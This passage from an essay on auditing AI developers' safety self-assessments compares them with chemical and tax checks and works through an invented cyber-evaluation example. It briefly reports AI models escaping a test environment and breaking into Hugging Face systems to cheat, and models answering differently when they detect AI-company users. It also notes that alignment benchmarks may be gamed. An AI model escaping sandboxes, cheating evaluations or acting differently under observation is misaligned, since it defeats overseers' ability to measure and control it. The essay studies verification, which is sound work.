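The thresholds are vague too. Microsoft rates a model "high" if it gives an expert "meaningful uplift" in developing and delivering a novel chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. A model can reach "critical", the next level, by giving an expert meaningful uplift in developing a "highly dangerous" novel threat. Two careful assessors could look at the same experiment and disagree about which level applies. The EU's Code of Practice is similarly vague. It calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues note, does not specify what that means.

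Chemical companies seem to have misread some of the rules on testing for genetic damage, but they had not written those rules. An AI developer often interprets a threshold it set itself, which gives it more latitude, somewhat like a taxpayer who could define what counts as income.

### Independent reports and the chance of a check

The IRS's *Federal Tax Compliance Research* (2023) finds that people misreport a type of income more when third-party reports and withholding cover less of it. AI has no close equivalent of the wage form, which an employer files whether or not the employee agrees. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators have the same access as ordinary users. Evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for anything more.

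The little evidence from AI partly fits the pattern from tax. CAISI reproduced some of DeepSeek's and Z.ai's benchmark scores, which other outsiders could also have checked. By contrast, the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters became known only because the company disclosed it. Meta's cyber tests fit less well, because Meta badly understated what its model could do even though outsiders could repeat the tests.

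Observers disagree about how closely California will check developers' claims. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, argues that the state's law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and her co-authors say the same law empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims, though they also want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate them. Both descriptions can be right, because an agency can have the power to verify claims and rarely use it. An agency that wanted to use it would also struggle to find staff because, according to a Fortune article (2026), most experts on frontier AI safety work for the developers.

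The largest developers face public scrutiny that most taxpayers don't. Tax returns are confidential, while rivals, journalists and safety researchers can read a published model report, and millions of people try the model. This scrutiny probably deters crude misstatements, but it mostly begins after release and misses models that a company uses only internally. The provider of a little-known recruitment tool receives hardly any of it.

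### What makes AI harder to check

ECHA has thousands of dossiers to check and tax authorities have millions of returns, but there are only a few dozen frontier models. An agency could examine all of them and still learn little about next year's models. A handful of companies make most frontier models, so a change in one company's methods can change many results at once. However, the exemptions that providers register under Article 6(3) of the AI Act may be numerous enough for ordinary sampling.

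Many AI risks also lack an agreed right answer. An examiner with a complete set of receipts can usually work out what a taxpayer owed, because tax law fixes it. Toxicologists can't look up the answer, but they do have standard guidelines for running a study. What an AI evaluation should measure is more contested than a clinical endpoint or an airworthiness standard, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). There isn't an accepted standard for a rigorous AI audit either, reports the journalist Jacek Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

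When an AI test gives a clear answer, it can often show only that a model has a capability, not that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a simulated network has that ability, but a model that fails may have been poorly elicited. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats evaluations as a way to establish lower bounds on capability. A checker can sometimes prove that a developer understated a capability but can seldom prove that it did not, so the accuracy of many determinations will probably remain unknown even after a thorough check.

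A registered chemical also stays the same substance, and a tax year is over before anyone audits it. Developers keep changing a model, its tools and its safeguards after assessing it, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. A model may also respond differently depending on who seems to be asking. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying the user's identity. According to Krywko, it reported in August 2026 that models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to detect.

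Tax authorities have a milder version of this problem. The IRS acknowledges that with new kinds of income, such as gains from digital assets, it needs time to learn how to find misreporting and then to complete enough audits to measure it. An AI regulator working at the same speed would be measuring errors in developers' assessments of models they had already replaced.

The size of a single error also matters more in AI. In Britain, about 2% of Self Assessment taxpayers accounted for half the tax lost, but none of them alone could do the Treasury much harm. In AI, one understated risk could outweigh all the others. Suppose an agency checks 30 determinations and finds 29 right. An error rate of about 3% would be excellent for chemical dossiers, but it would be very bad if the thirtieth model could help a novice make a biological weapon and the developer had released it without safeguards.

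### Cotra's objection

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that there is much for an auditor to verify yet. She wrote in September, after OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, when many people were discussing how outsiders could verify such commitments. Cotra sees value in work on verification but thinks the talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature.

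Her argument concerns the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Companies do not make structured, standardised claims about this risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught the models to game them. It is hard to estimate an upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because nobody knows whether AI that improves itself will suddenly become far more capable.

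Cotra adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about loss of control. An auditor could therefore confirm every claim in a model report and still miss the main danger, while readers took the word "audited" as reassurance. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, similarly warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that badly designed audit schemes could overlook the most consequential ways AI causes harm.

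Cotra instead wants much more evidence. Outside investigators would form hypotheses about the risk, find creative ways to test them and publish as much of the underlying data as possible. Companies could then copy one another's methods, and independent scientists could judge the evaluators as well as the developers. She cites METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face as a partial example, because METR published its methodology but not its prompts or code.

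A scientific consensus on loss of control could take a long time to emerge. *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Svante Arrhenius first estimated the warming effect of human carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, probably about eighty years before there was anything like a scientific consensus. If the study of loss of control is still at such an early stage, AI auditors have no equivalent of the correct figure that a tax examiner compares with the declared one.

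A checker can find many errors without knowing how dangerous a model is, by asking whether the evidence exists, whether the developer gathered it as described, and whether it supports the conclusion. METR did this with Anthropic's employee survey. It found fault with the follow-up questions, the published account and the inference from the answers, and it needed no settled theory of AI risk to do so. The German chemical assessors worked similarly, checking thousands of dossiers without repeating any experiments.

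Critics can also check some of the assumptions behind a conclusion. *Declare and Justify* (2024) identifies one that developers usually leave unstated. They assume that if evaluators can't get a model to do certain substitute tasks, it probably lacks the dangerous capability. The paper argues that regulation should require developers to state and defend such assumptions. A critic could then look for a model that fails the substitute tasks but can still do the dangerous thing.

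The reply answers only part of the objection. A developer could pass all these checks with a well-documented test of the wrong thing, and a checker who examines only the claims in a report won't notice a question it leaves out. Cotra is right that verification can't yet settle whether a model would resist human control. Her objection is much weaker for other self-assessments. An authority can find out whether a recruitment tool profiles applicants, how much computing power a company used to train a model, or whether a safety filter was running, without waiting for the science of AI risk to mature.

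### Why 24% of dossier entries does not mean 24% of AI claims

The mechanisms of misreporting in chemicals and tax also apply to AI, but the percentages do not. A checker has good reason to expect more errors where a developer has replaced a test with an argument, or where nobody outside the company can see the facts. But the 24% failure rate among the German chemical entries does not imply that about 24% of AI developers' claims are wrong.

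Oertel and colleagues were checking whether companies had met the information requirements, so the 24% is not a rate of false statements. The closest AI equivalent would be the share of claims with inadequate evidence, and some of those claims, like Anthropic's about Opus 4.6, may still be right.

The figure also depends on how closely the assessors looked. The rate was 8% after the first screening. According to the Food Packaging Forum, a non-profit foundation, it was 19% in 2018, when the assessors had checked the form of companies' justifications but had not finished examining difficult cases more closely. None of these stages corresponds to a particular depth of check on an AI model report.

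Even among chemicals, the 24% failure rate is an average over eight very different endpoints, whose rates range from 9% to 46%. Without ecotoxicity, which has the highest rate, the average would be about 21%. Rates for American tax vary even more, from 1% to 55%, under a single tax authority. If the rate for wages is useless for predicting the rate for sole proprietors' profits, we can't infer much about AI from the rate for chemical dossiers.

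There is also no agreed way to count the claims in an AI developer's model report. Each chemical dossier had the same eight entries, but developers choose how many statements to include in a model report. If 5 of a report's 20 claims about dangerous capabilities lack support, the failure rate is 25%. Adding 30 accurate statements about release dates, languages and intended uses would lower the rate to 10%, even though the same 5 claims would still lack support.

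## Checking a self-assessment step by step

Checking a model report takes six steps. The first is to choose which claims to count, before judging any of them. With small changes, the same steps work for a provider's decision that its system is not high-risk. They cover verification, which is one half of auditing as Brundage and colleagues define it. The other half is assessing a company's systems and practices against outside standards.

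The steps in this section use an invented example. A developer reports that its new model solved 5 of 50 cyber tasks, with one attempt at each. Its safety framework sets the capability threshold at 25 solved tasks. The developer concludes that the model is below the threshold and releases it without stronger safeguards.

### Step 1: list the claims and decide what would make each one wrong

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers who submit papers to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, attach a "claim inventory" listing every safety claim, its scope, the material needed to evaluate it and the main sources of uncertainty. A regulator could demand the same list from a developer. Otherwise, whoever checks the self-assessment has to compile the list from the developer's report.

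Vishwarupe and colleagues also separate descriptive claims, such as "the model solved 5 of 50 tasks", from normative ones, such as "the model is below the threshold". A checker can trace each normative claim back to the descriptive claims that support it. The checker can then skip details that don't support any normative claim, such as release dates and lists of languages.

For the cyber case, the list might look like this.

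| Claim | What would make it wrong | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model solved 5 of the 50 tasks | The logs show another number, or the model cheated on some tasks | Logs and grades for all 50 attempts |
| The developer tested the model it released | The released version had more training or better tools | Version records |
| The test brought out the model's ability | Better elicitation solves many more tasks | The model and the tasks |
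| A model that solves fewer than 25 tasks can't carry out a serious attack | A model with a lower score completes a realistic simulated attack | The developer's reasons for choosing 25, and results from other tests |
| The model is below the threshold | It solves 25 or more under conditions fixed in advance | All of the above |

Those conditions have to include the number of attempts, the tools and the amount of text the model may process, because "25 tasks" means little without them. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a similar plan to attach a set of tests to each capability threshold and define beforehand which results count as exceeding it.

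The conditions should also allow for chance. If every task has a 10% chance of success, a second run of the same 50 tasks will give a score between 2 and 9 about 94% of the time. A score of 8 on the second run therefore doesn't show that the developer misreported its original score of 5.

Developers rarely state what result would prove their conclusions wrong. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* examined three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of them included a concrete description of what would falsify its conclusions. If the checker can't think of such a result either, the claim is too vague to check, and the developer should reword it. It is also a bad sign if the developer changes the condition after the results arrive.

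### Step 2: check that nothing is missing

In ECHA's completeness check, software looks for gaps, and staff then read the parts it can't assess. ECHA's *Information on manual verification at completeness check* (2024) lists six such parts, including the identity of the substance and the reasons for leaving out a test.

The rules on form are strict. A company can't write "not available" where the chemical name belongs. If it says a test is technically impossible, it must name the method tried and the property of the substance that made it fail. An expert opinion in an attachment doesn't count unless the company summarises it in the right field.

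ECHA added the manual check in June 2016. By February 2017 its staff had read 1,653 dossiers, a third of those submitted, and had sent back 20% of those they read, according to Teknoscienze's *Enhanced completeness check delivers its first results*. The most common problems were the substance's identity (180 dossiers) and the reasons for waiving data (136). Staff checked dossiers that met certain criteria, according to an ECHA presentation, so the 20% figure does not describe the dossiers they didn't read.

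Of the returned dossiers, 95% passed on the second attempt. The check is binding because a company whose first registration stays incomplete gets no registration number, as the Food Packaging Forum explains. But it only confirms that each section contains something relevant, so a dossier full of weak studies can pass.

The nearest equivalent for AI is the STREAM standard, which covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria. A report should give, among other things:

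- the exact version of the model and the safeguards that were active during the test;
- the elicitation methods, including limits on time and tokens;
- the number of runs and the uncertainty of the score;
- a comparison with human performance, or a reason for leaving it out;
- the scores that would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether the developer chose them before the test.

An assessor gives each criterion one point, half a point or none, and counts only what is in the report. Developers may leave out hazardous details if an independent body confirms that it has seen them. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each met fully or partly by at least one of the three 2025 reports compared. No report met any of the other seven, which included a full account of elicitation. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* offers a similar standard for models that a company uses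 only internally, and is meant to suit three sets of rules, including the EU's Code of Practice.

Leaving tasks out of a test can change the score. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) cites a result of 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Cybench, a set of cyber tasks. The figure covers 37 of the 42 tasks on the paper's list, and the only explanation for omitting the other five is "infrastructure constraints". The model solved about 20 tasks, so its score on the full set could be from 48% to 60%. Under ECHA's rule for technically impossible tests, the developer would have had to explain what it tried and what failed.

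In the invented cyber case, the report gives no token limit and does not state whether the model's safeguards were on. If they were, some of the 45 failures may be refusals. The checker should ask for both facts before going further.

STREAM has the same limit as ECHA's check. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can satisfy STREAM even if the evaluations are badly flawed. A checker should be suspicious when nearly every report passes this step but many fail the next, or when the same phrases recur across reports. ECHA's form includes ready-made sentences for waiving a test, and the agency has to remind companies that a sentence on the list may not apply to their substance.

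### Step 3: check the reasoning

A developer can report its results completely and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. The checker now asks whether the tests measure the dangerous capability, whether the scores support the developer's conclusion, and whether the developer has justified any evidence it used in place of a direct test.

The format of a test can hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers ran a harder version, in which the model has to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have stopped distinguishing between good models.

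Without human scores for comparison, test results may not show how capable a model is. When outside researchers added human experts' scores to Google DeepMind's six tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model was ahead on three and roughly level on the other three. One of those comparisons is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. Even so, readers could not have known from the developer's chart alone that the model was performing at about expert level.

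The weakest step in the cyber case is probably the threshold of 25. In many cyber evaluations, a model has to find a hidden piece of text in a target system. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends that reviewers ask whether such exercises test real offensive ability or only puzzle-solving. A developer could answer with evidence that models which solve few of these tasks also fail in realistic simulated attacks. If the developer chose 25 because it is half of 50, the checker should record the threshold as unsupported.

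Results from an earlier model can be a reasonable substitute for a direct test. METR's (2025) example safety framework, prepared with the EU's Code of Practice in mind, has a section on "similarly safe or safer models". A checker can treat an argument from an earlier model's results as a toxicologist treats read-across from one chemical to a similar one, and require a sound direct test of the earlier model, a reason to think the two models are alike in the capability at issue, and no new tool or training that would make them differ.

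Similar average scores are not enough to show that two models are equally capable. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do better overall than their predecessors but worse on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. Newer models also gain more from large token budgets, so two models that score the same with a small budget may score very differently with a large one.

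Errors can also build up along a chain of comparisons. If a developer calls each new model "no more capable" when it solves at most two more tasks than the last one, the number of tasks solved could rise from 5 to 15 over five releases without any direct assessment. McCaslin and colleagues warn of this kind of gradual increase. A checker can prevent it by comparing every model with the last one that the developer tested directly, and by requiring a new test once the total difference exceeds a fixed amount.

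### Step 4: read the logs and repeat selected tests

Logs record what a model did in each attempt, so they can show why it failed. The model may have refused, lost access to a tool, or run out of tokens while still making progress, and none of these failures proves that it lacks the skill.

Logs can also expose false successes, which a table of scores would show only as good results. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face. They obtained information there that helped them cheat, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS.

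Repeating every evaluation would cost too much. The Frontier Model Forum suggests concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The checker should first repeat a chosen test exactly as the developer ran it, which can reveal faulty code, biased grading or a score that depends on the wording of one prompt. The checker should then run the test again with its own elicitation methods. If it skips the exact repeat and gets a higher score, it won't know whether the developer made a mistake or used a weaker method.

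The token budget is often the most important part of elicitation. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual size on most of them. Larger budgets raised scores substantially in cybersecurity and on a set of research-level mathematics problems, but on a medical benchmark every model's score levelled off within the usual budget.

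In AISI's cyber tests, the best models given 2.5 million tokens per task had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. Given 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. In simulated attacks on whole networks, AISI found that increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at 100 million.

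If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is a lower bound on the model's ability. The checker can keep raising the budget until the score levels off or the cost exceeds what a plausible attacker could pay. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one company's policy of matching its elicitation effort to the resources of the attackers it worries about. The reviewers approved of this policy but wanted the company to specify those resources.

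Checkers can overestimate or underestimate a model at this step. If they tune their prompts on the same tasks they use for the final score, they will overestimate it, so AISI keeps separate tasks for tuning and testing. If the checker's score is lower than the developer's, the checker has probably drawn out less of the model's ability and should not treat the result as reassuring. Limited access can also lead checkers to underestimate a model, as Charnock and colleagues point out. A model that recognises the test may also behave differently in it.

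### What repeated attempts reveal in the cyber case

A model that solves 5 of 50 tasks at the first attempt may have a small chance of solving each task, or it may solve a few reliably and the rest almost never. Further attempts are likely to solve more new tasks in the first case. If a model has probability *p* of solving a task in one attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to predict rare behaviour.

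If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If all 50 tasks are like this, the model will solve about 33 of them, well above the threshold of 25. If it always solves the same five tasks and never solves the others, it will still have solved only five after ten attempts at each.

| How the model's ability is spread over the 50 tasks | Solved in one attempt (average) | Solved within ten attempts (average) |
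|---|---|---|
| A 10% chance at every task | 5 | 33 |
| Chances that vary widely around an average of 10% | 5 | 23 |
| Five tasks always solved, 45 never | 5 | 5 |

The middle row assumes that the chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 that *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses for this purpose. With parameters of 0.5 and 4.5, nearly a quarter of the tasks have a chance below 1%, and a few have a much higher one. The expected result is just under the threshold, so an actual run could easily land on either side.

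The developer's score of 5 fits all three rows. A second attempt at each task separates the top row from the bottom one. A model that is reliable at five tasks will solve the same five again. A model with a 10% chance of solving each task will again solve about five, but mostly different ones, and the chance that it repeats all of the first five is 1 in 100,000. The checker therefore needs the result of every attempt at every task, because an average doesn't show which tasks the model solved.

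Telling the top row from the middle row takes more attempts. A task with a 10% chance of success will still fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. A checker needs 29 straight failures to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the chance is below 10%. Kazdan and colleagues therefore recommend spending extra attempts on the hardest tasks, since more attempts at a task the model has already solved several times add little information. They also found that fitting a straight line to results from a few attempts and extending it to many, a common shortcut, can give poor predictions.

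The cost is modest. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, ten attempts at each of 50 tasks, or 500 runs, would cost about $5,000. The checker's working time would probably cost more.

The developer might reply that its threshold was always meant for one attempt. In that case its determination is right as written, and the remaining dispute is whether the threshold makes sense. Testing with ten attempts is the better guide if an attacker can retry unnoticed, though one attempt may be better if the first failure alerts the defenders.

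An attacker also has to recognise success, which is easy with a stolen password but hard with a laboratory protocol. McFadyen and colleagues tested how much this knowledge matters by telling models in one group of runs whether each answer was correct, and in another only that their answer had been saved. The feedback helped most on an exam of expert knowledge and on one software benchmark. The formula assumes that each attempt starts afresh, so a model that learns from its failures could do better than 33.

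### Step 5: record the result and decide who bears the burden

The checker now marks each claim right, wrong or undetermined, because a single grade for the whole report wouldn't show these differences. In the cyber case, "the model solved 5 of 50 tasks" may be right while "the model is below the threshold" stays undetermined until someone runs the repeated attempts.

Two people should judge each claim separately before they compare notes. The researchers who applied STREAM to the three model reports mostly did this. They discussed their disagreements, settled a few by majority vote, and, before finishing, invited the companies to object. If two checkers often disagree about the same kind of claim, the conditions from the first step are probably too loose.

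Even when a claim is undetermined, the model either gets stronger safeguards or doesn't. Vishwarupe and colleagues would put the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim. Under their proposal, a claim whose evidence nobody can review, even in confidence, may appear as background but may not support the conclusion that a model is below a threshold. Chemical law is similarly strict. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) has rechecked old registrations for completeness, and a company that does not supply missing information in time loses its registration and its access to the market, according to AgroPages' *ECHA to review completeness of registrations*.

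This rule would be unfair to AI developers if applied without limits. Tests can seldom prove that a model lacks an ability, so a strict checker could leave every determination unresolved indefinitely. The developer should instead have to prove a claim that tests can establish, such as "fewer than 25 tasks within ten attempts, at 50 million tokens each".

The checker should also record the reason for the uncertainty, because the right response depends on it. A developer that kept no logs or withheld them should treat the model as above the threshold until it produces the evidence. If the checker ran out of time, the determination can stand for now, but the published result should list the claim as unchecked. The hardest case is when both sides did their work and the science can't settle the question. Then it seems reasonable to risk the less harmful mistake. For a model that might help with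 a serious attack, that will usually mean applying the safeguards, which doesn't imply that the developer did anything wrong.

A growing share of undetermined claims suggests a problem with the whole system. Developers may have learned to write claims that nobody can test, or checkers may have too little time to check each claim.

### Step 6: reopen the assessment when something changes

AISI's early lessons list several changes after a model's release that could justify new tests, including a major update, a new tool such as web search, a longer context window, and a service that lets customers train the model further. A change in safeguards could also justify new tests, because filters can stop covering part of the traffic while the model stays the same.

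Some triggers for reassessment come from outside the company. Somebody may publish better software for running AI agents or a new way to get around safeguards. Cheaper tokens can also make a determination outdated, even if the developer has changed nothing, because attackers can then afford budgets that the original test treated as unrealistic. No single event marks this kind of change, but an expiry date would prompt a new assessment anyway.

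Rechecking every claim after each update would be too much work for both sides. The list from the first step shows which claims depend on what, so they can recheck only the claims that an update affects. If the developer in the cyber case gives its model a tool for scanning networks, the claims about elicitation and the threshold need a new check, but the count of 5 in the original test does not.

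The new check can also vary in depth, and AISI has described three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality control and reporting. If they find something worrying, specialists spend one to two weeks on manual work, and the most serious cases get several weeks of work with outside experts. But automated tests may miss a problem that would have triggered deeper testing. AISI treats this as an open question, so a checker should sometimes run the deeper tests even when the automated ones find nothing.

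### The same steps for a borderline hiring tool

A provider sells software that compares each CV with the requirements in a job advertisement and marks the application green or red. It keeps the applications in order of arrival, and a recruiter decides whom to invite. The provider has registered the software as not high-risk because it performs a "preparatory task" under Article 6(3) of the AI Act.

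The self-classification depends on the claims that the marks only prepare the recruiter's assessment and that the software does not profile applicants. Both must be true, because profiling cancels the exemption. The checker could decide in advance to reject the first claim if the provider intends the marks to replace reading CVs, and the second if a mark depends on a judgement about the person.

The provider's file should cover every function of the product, including optional ones, and should predate the first sale. The checker should also collect the instructions, advertisements and sales presentations, because the Act, in Osborne Clarke's edition, defines "intended purpose" by what the provider states in these as well as in the technical documentation. A provider describes two different purposes if it writes "supports the recruiter" in its file and "never read an unsuitable CV again" in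 its advertising.

The reasoning about profiling is harder. The Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. A mark meaning "has a forklift licence" reports a fact from the CV, while one meaning "suitable" evaluates the applicant. "Has five years of relevant experience" lies in between, because the software has to assess which experience is relevant.

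The checker can test this directly by submitting invented CVs, perhaps 100 pairs that meet the same listed requirements but differ in one other respect, such as a gap in employment. If the CV with the gap often gets a red mark when the other gets a green one, the marks depend on more than the provider says.

The next source is customers' usage logs. Suppose they show that recruiters opened 540 of 600 applications with a green mark and 20 of 400 with a red one. The marks then largely determine which applications get read. Together with advertising that promises less reading, this would be strong evidence against classifying the tool as "preparatory". The logs alone would not prove the classification wrong, because the exemption depends on the purpose the provider intended, and customers may be ignoring the instructions.

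If the marks cover only licences and diplomas, comparing the paired CVs turns up nothing else, and the sales material matches the file, the checker can record both claims as correct. If the software also judges relevant experience, lawyers may disagree about whether that counts as profiling, and the second claim could remain undetermined. The provider should then have to prove its claim, because it is claiming an exception. It could instead remove that function or accept the high-risk duties. If the provider has no file, it has broken the duty to document its assessment, whichever class is correct.

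The authority should recheck the self-assessment if the provider adds a match score, lets customers sort by colour, changes its advertising or replaces the underlying AI model. It should not wait for a "substantial modification", because the Act's definition of that term refers to an initial conformity assessment, the formal check for high-risk systems. A provider that has declared itself exempt may never have carried one out.

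## Who should check, with what access and at whose expense

To repeat the cyber test in the invented example, a checker needs the model, the tasks, the logs and the version records, all of which the developer holds. A government may be able to demand them. An auditor has to negotiate a contract for them, while an evaluator inside the company can often look them up. Three large developers also want to set up a standards body, which could require its members to cooperate with checkers. The table compares these four kinds of checker as of December 2026.

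| Checker | Access | Expertise | Independence | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Broad on paper in the EU, by agreement in the US and Britain | High in places, but staff are scarce | Takes no fee from the developer, but may face political pressure | The EU's AI Office can demand information and model access; America's CAISI and Britain's AISI can't |
| Auditor hired by the developer | Whatever the contract allows | Varies, with no accepted accreditation | Weak, because the developer chooses and pays | None |
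| Evaluator inside the company | Internal systems, staff and documents | High, but few people can do it | Depends on the terms, especially on who controls the report | None |
| Industry standards body | Undecided | Probably high | Weak, because developers are founding it | None, apart from rules its members accept |

### How much access a conclusion requires

Under the EU's Code of Practice, "appropriate" access for outside evaluators may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". In their January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues match each phrase to an access level:

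- AL1 ("best practice"): evaluators can send the model prompts and read its answers, but they get little other information. This might be enough for a minor update.
- AL2 ("the state of the art"): evaluators also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and get substantial information about the model. This might suit a large jump in capability.
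- AL3 ("more innovative"): evaluators can inspect the whole model, train it further and get comprehensive information. This might suit a model whose release depends on the result.

The matching is the researchers' own proposal, and the AI Office may read the Code differently.

In the cyber case, an evaluator who could test only the public version might get many refusals and learn little about the model's skill. With a version that doesn't refuse, the evaluator could find out whether the model is able to do the tasks it had refused. An evaluator who could also train the model further could find out whether a little extra training raises its score from 5 tasks to 30. But deeper access carries risks for the developer. Outsiders can work out details of a model's architecture from its word probabilities, and a malicious evaluator could use a version without refusals to plan an attack.

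Even complete access to a model doesn't reveal how the company runs it. An evaluator at AL3 could have examined every part of Claude without learning that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were not running on the contractors' traffic. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade the audit as a whole, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The two scales measure different things, so an audit with AL3 access isn't necessarily an AAL-3 audit.

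| Level | How the auditor works | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | A particular system has certain properties, provided the company's information is right | Best current practice; proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | The company's handling of risk, beyond one system, does or does not match its claims | Proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
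| AAL-3 | Takes few assumptions for granted and covers the full range of systems and processes | Broad conclusions about the company's risks, though significant deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Tests even the assumption that the company is honest | The company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Today's best audits can't rule out that a developer misled the auditor. METR's check of GPT-5, for example, relied partly on OpenAI's answers. Someone who reads that an outsider has verified a claim should ask which of the facts behind it came from the developer.

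Many of the people who wrote the AAL proposal work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would benefit from more demand for audits. That is a reason to be cautious about their enthusiasm for auditing, but it gives little reason to doubt their admission that nobody can yet carry out half of the levels they propose.

### What governments can demand

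The EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers than the other checkers in the table. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission, which the Office is part of, can demand the documentation that a provider of a general-purpose model must keep and any further information needed to assess compliance. If this is not enough, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A scientific panel can prompt an investigation by sending the Office an alert.

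These powers have limits. When the Office is only checking compliance, it has to find the developer's information insufficient before it tests anything, so a report that is complete and well written but wrong could delay a test. The Act covers models on the EU market, so the Office probably can't demand access to a model that an American company uses only for its own research, even though that may be the company's most capable model.

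A national market surveillance authority is responsible for checking an exempted recruitment tool. Under Article 80, the authority must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the provider wrongly classified the system as not high-risk. It may also make appropriate checks using the EU database, so it doesn't have to wait for a complaint.

American institutes have to ask developers for access to their models. An executive order of June 2026 gives the government up to 30 days to review frontier models before their release, but developers' participation is voluntary, according to Hayes, Jolson and colleagues in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. That allows up to about 21 working days, far more than the week or less that some outside evaluators have had. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation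 framework* that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models. Outsiders therefore can't tell what a model has to do to pass, and a developer that announces a successful review is asking the public to trust the government as well as the developer.

Congress is considering three bills that would put checks on a legal footing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. They differ in who would do the testing:

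- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them.
- The MONITOR Act would require government approval before release but leave the testing to independent verification organisations.
- The revised FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent organisations, and it contains no binding federal safety standards.

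Hashim and his co-authors consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. They say MONITOR's licensing would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, which suggests that the voluntary review is less optional in practice than on paper.

The FRONTIER Act has changed since its introduction in July 2026. The first version required risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depended on a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws, but none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the original, has not formally signed on to Democrat Lori Trahan's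 revised version, so its chances of passing are uncertain.

In September OpenAI supported the original bill's requirement for independent audits, its first endorsement of a federal mandate of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A mandate would suit a company that already pays for outside assessments, because its rivals would have to pay for them too. But without binding standards, auditors under the revised bill might have little except a developer's own framework to judge it against.

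### Auditors whom the developer chooses

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the White House that they will each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for completing the audits. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls, so some auditors may start work before the standards they are supposed to check are in place.

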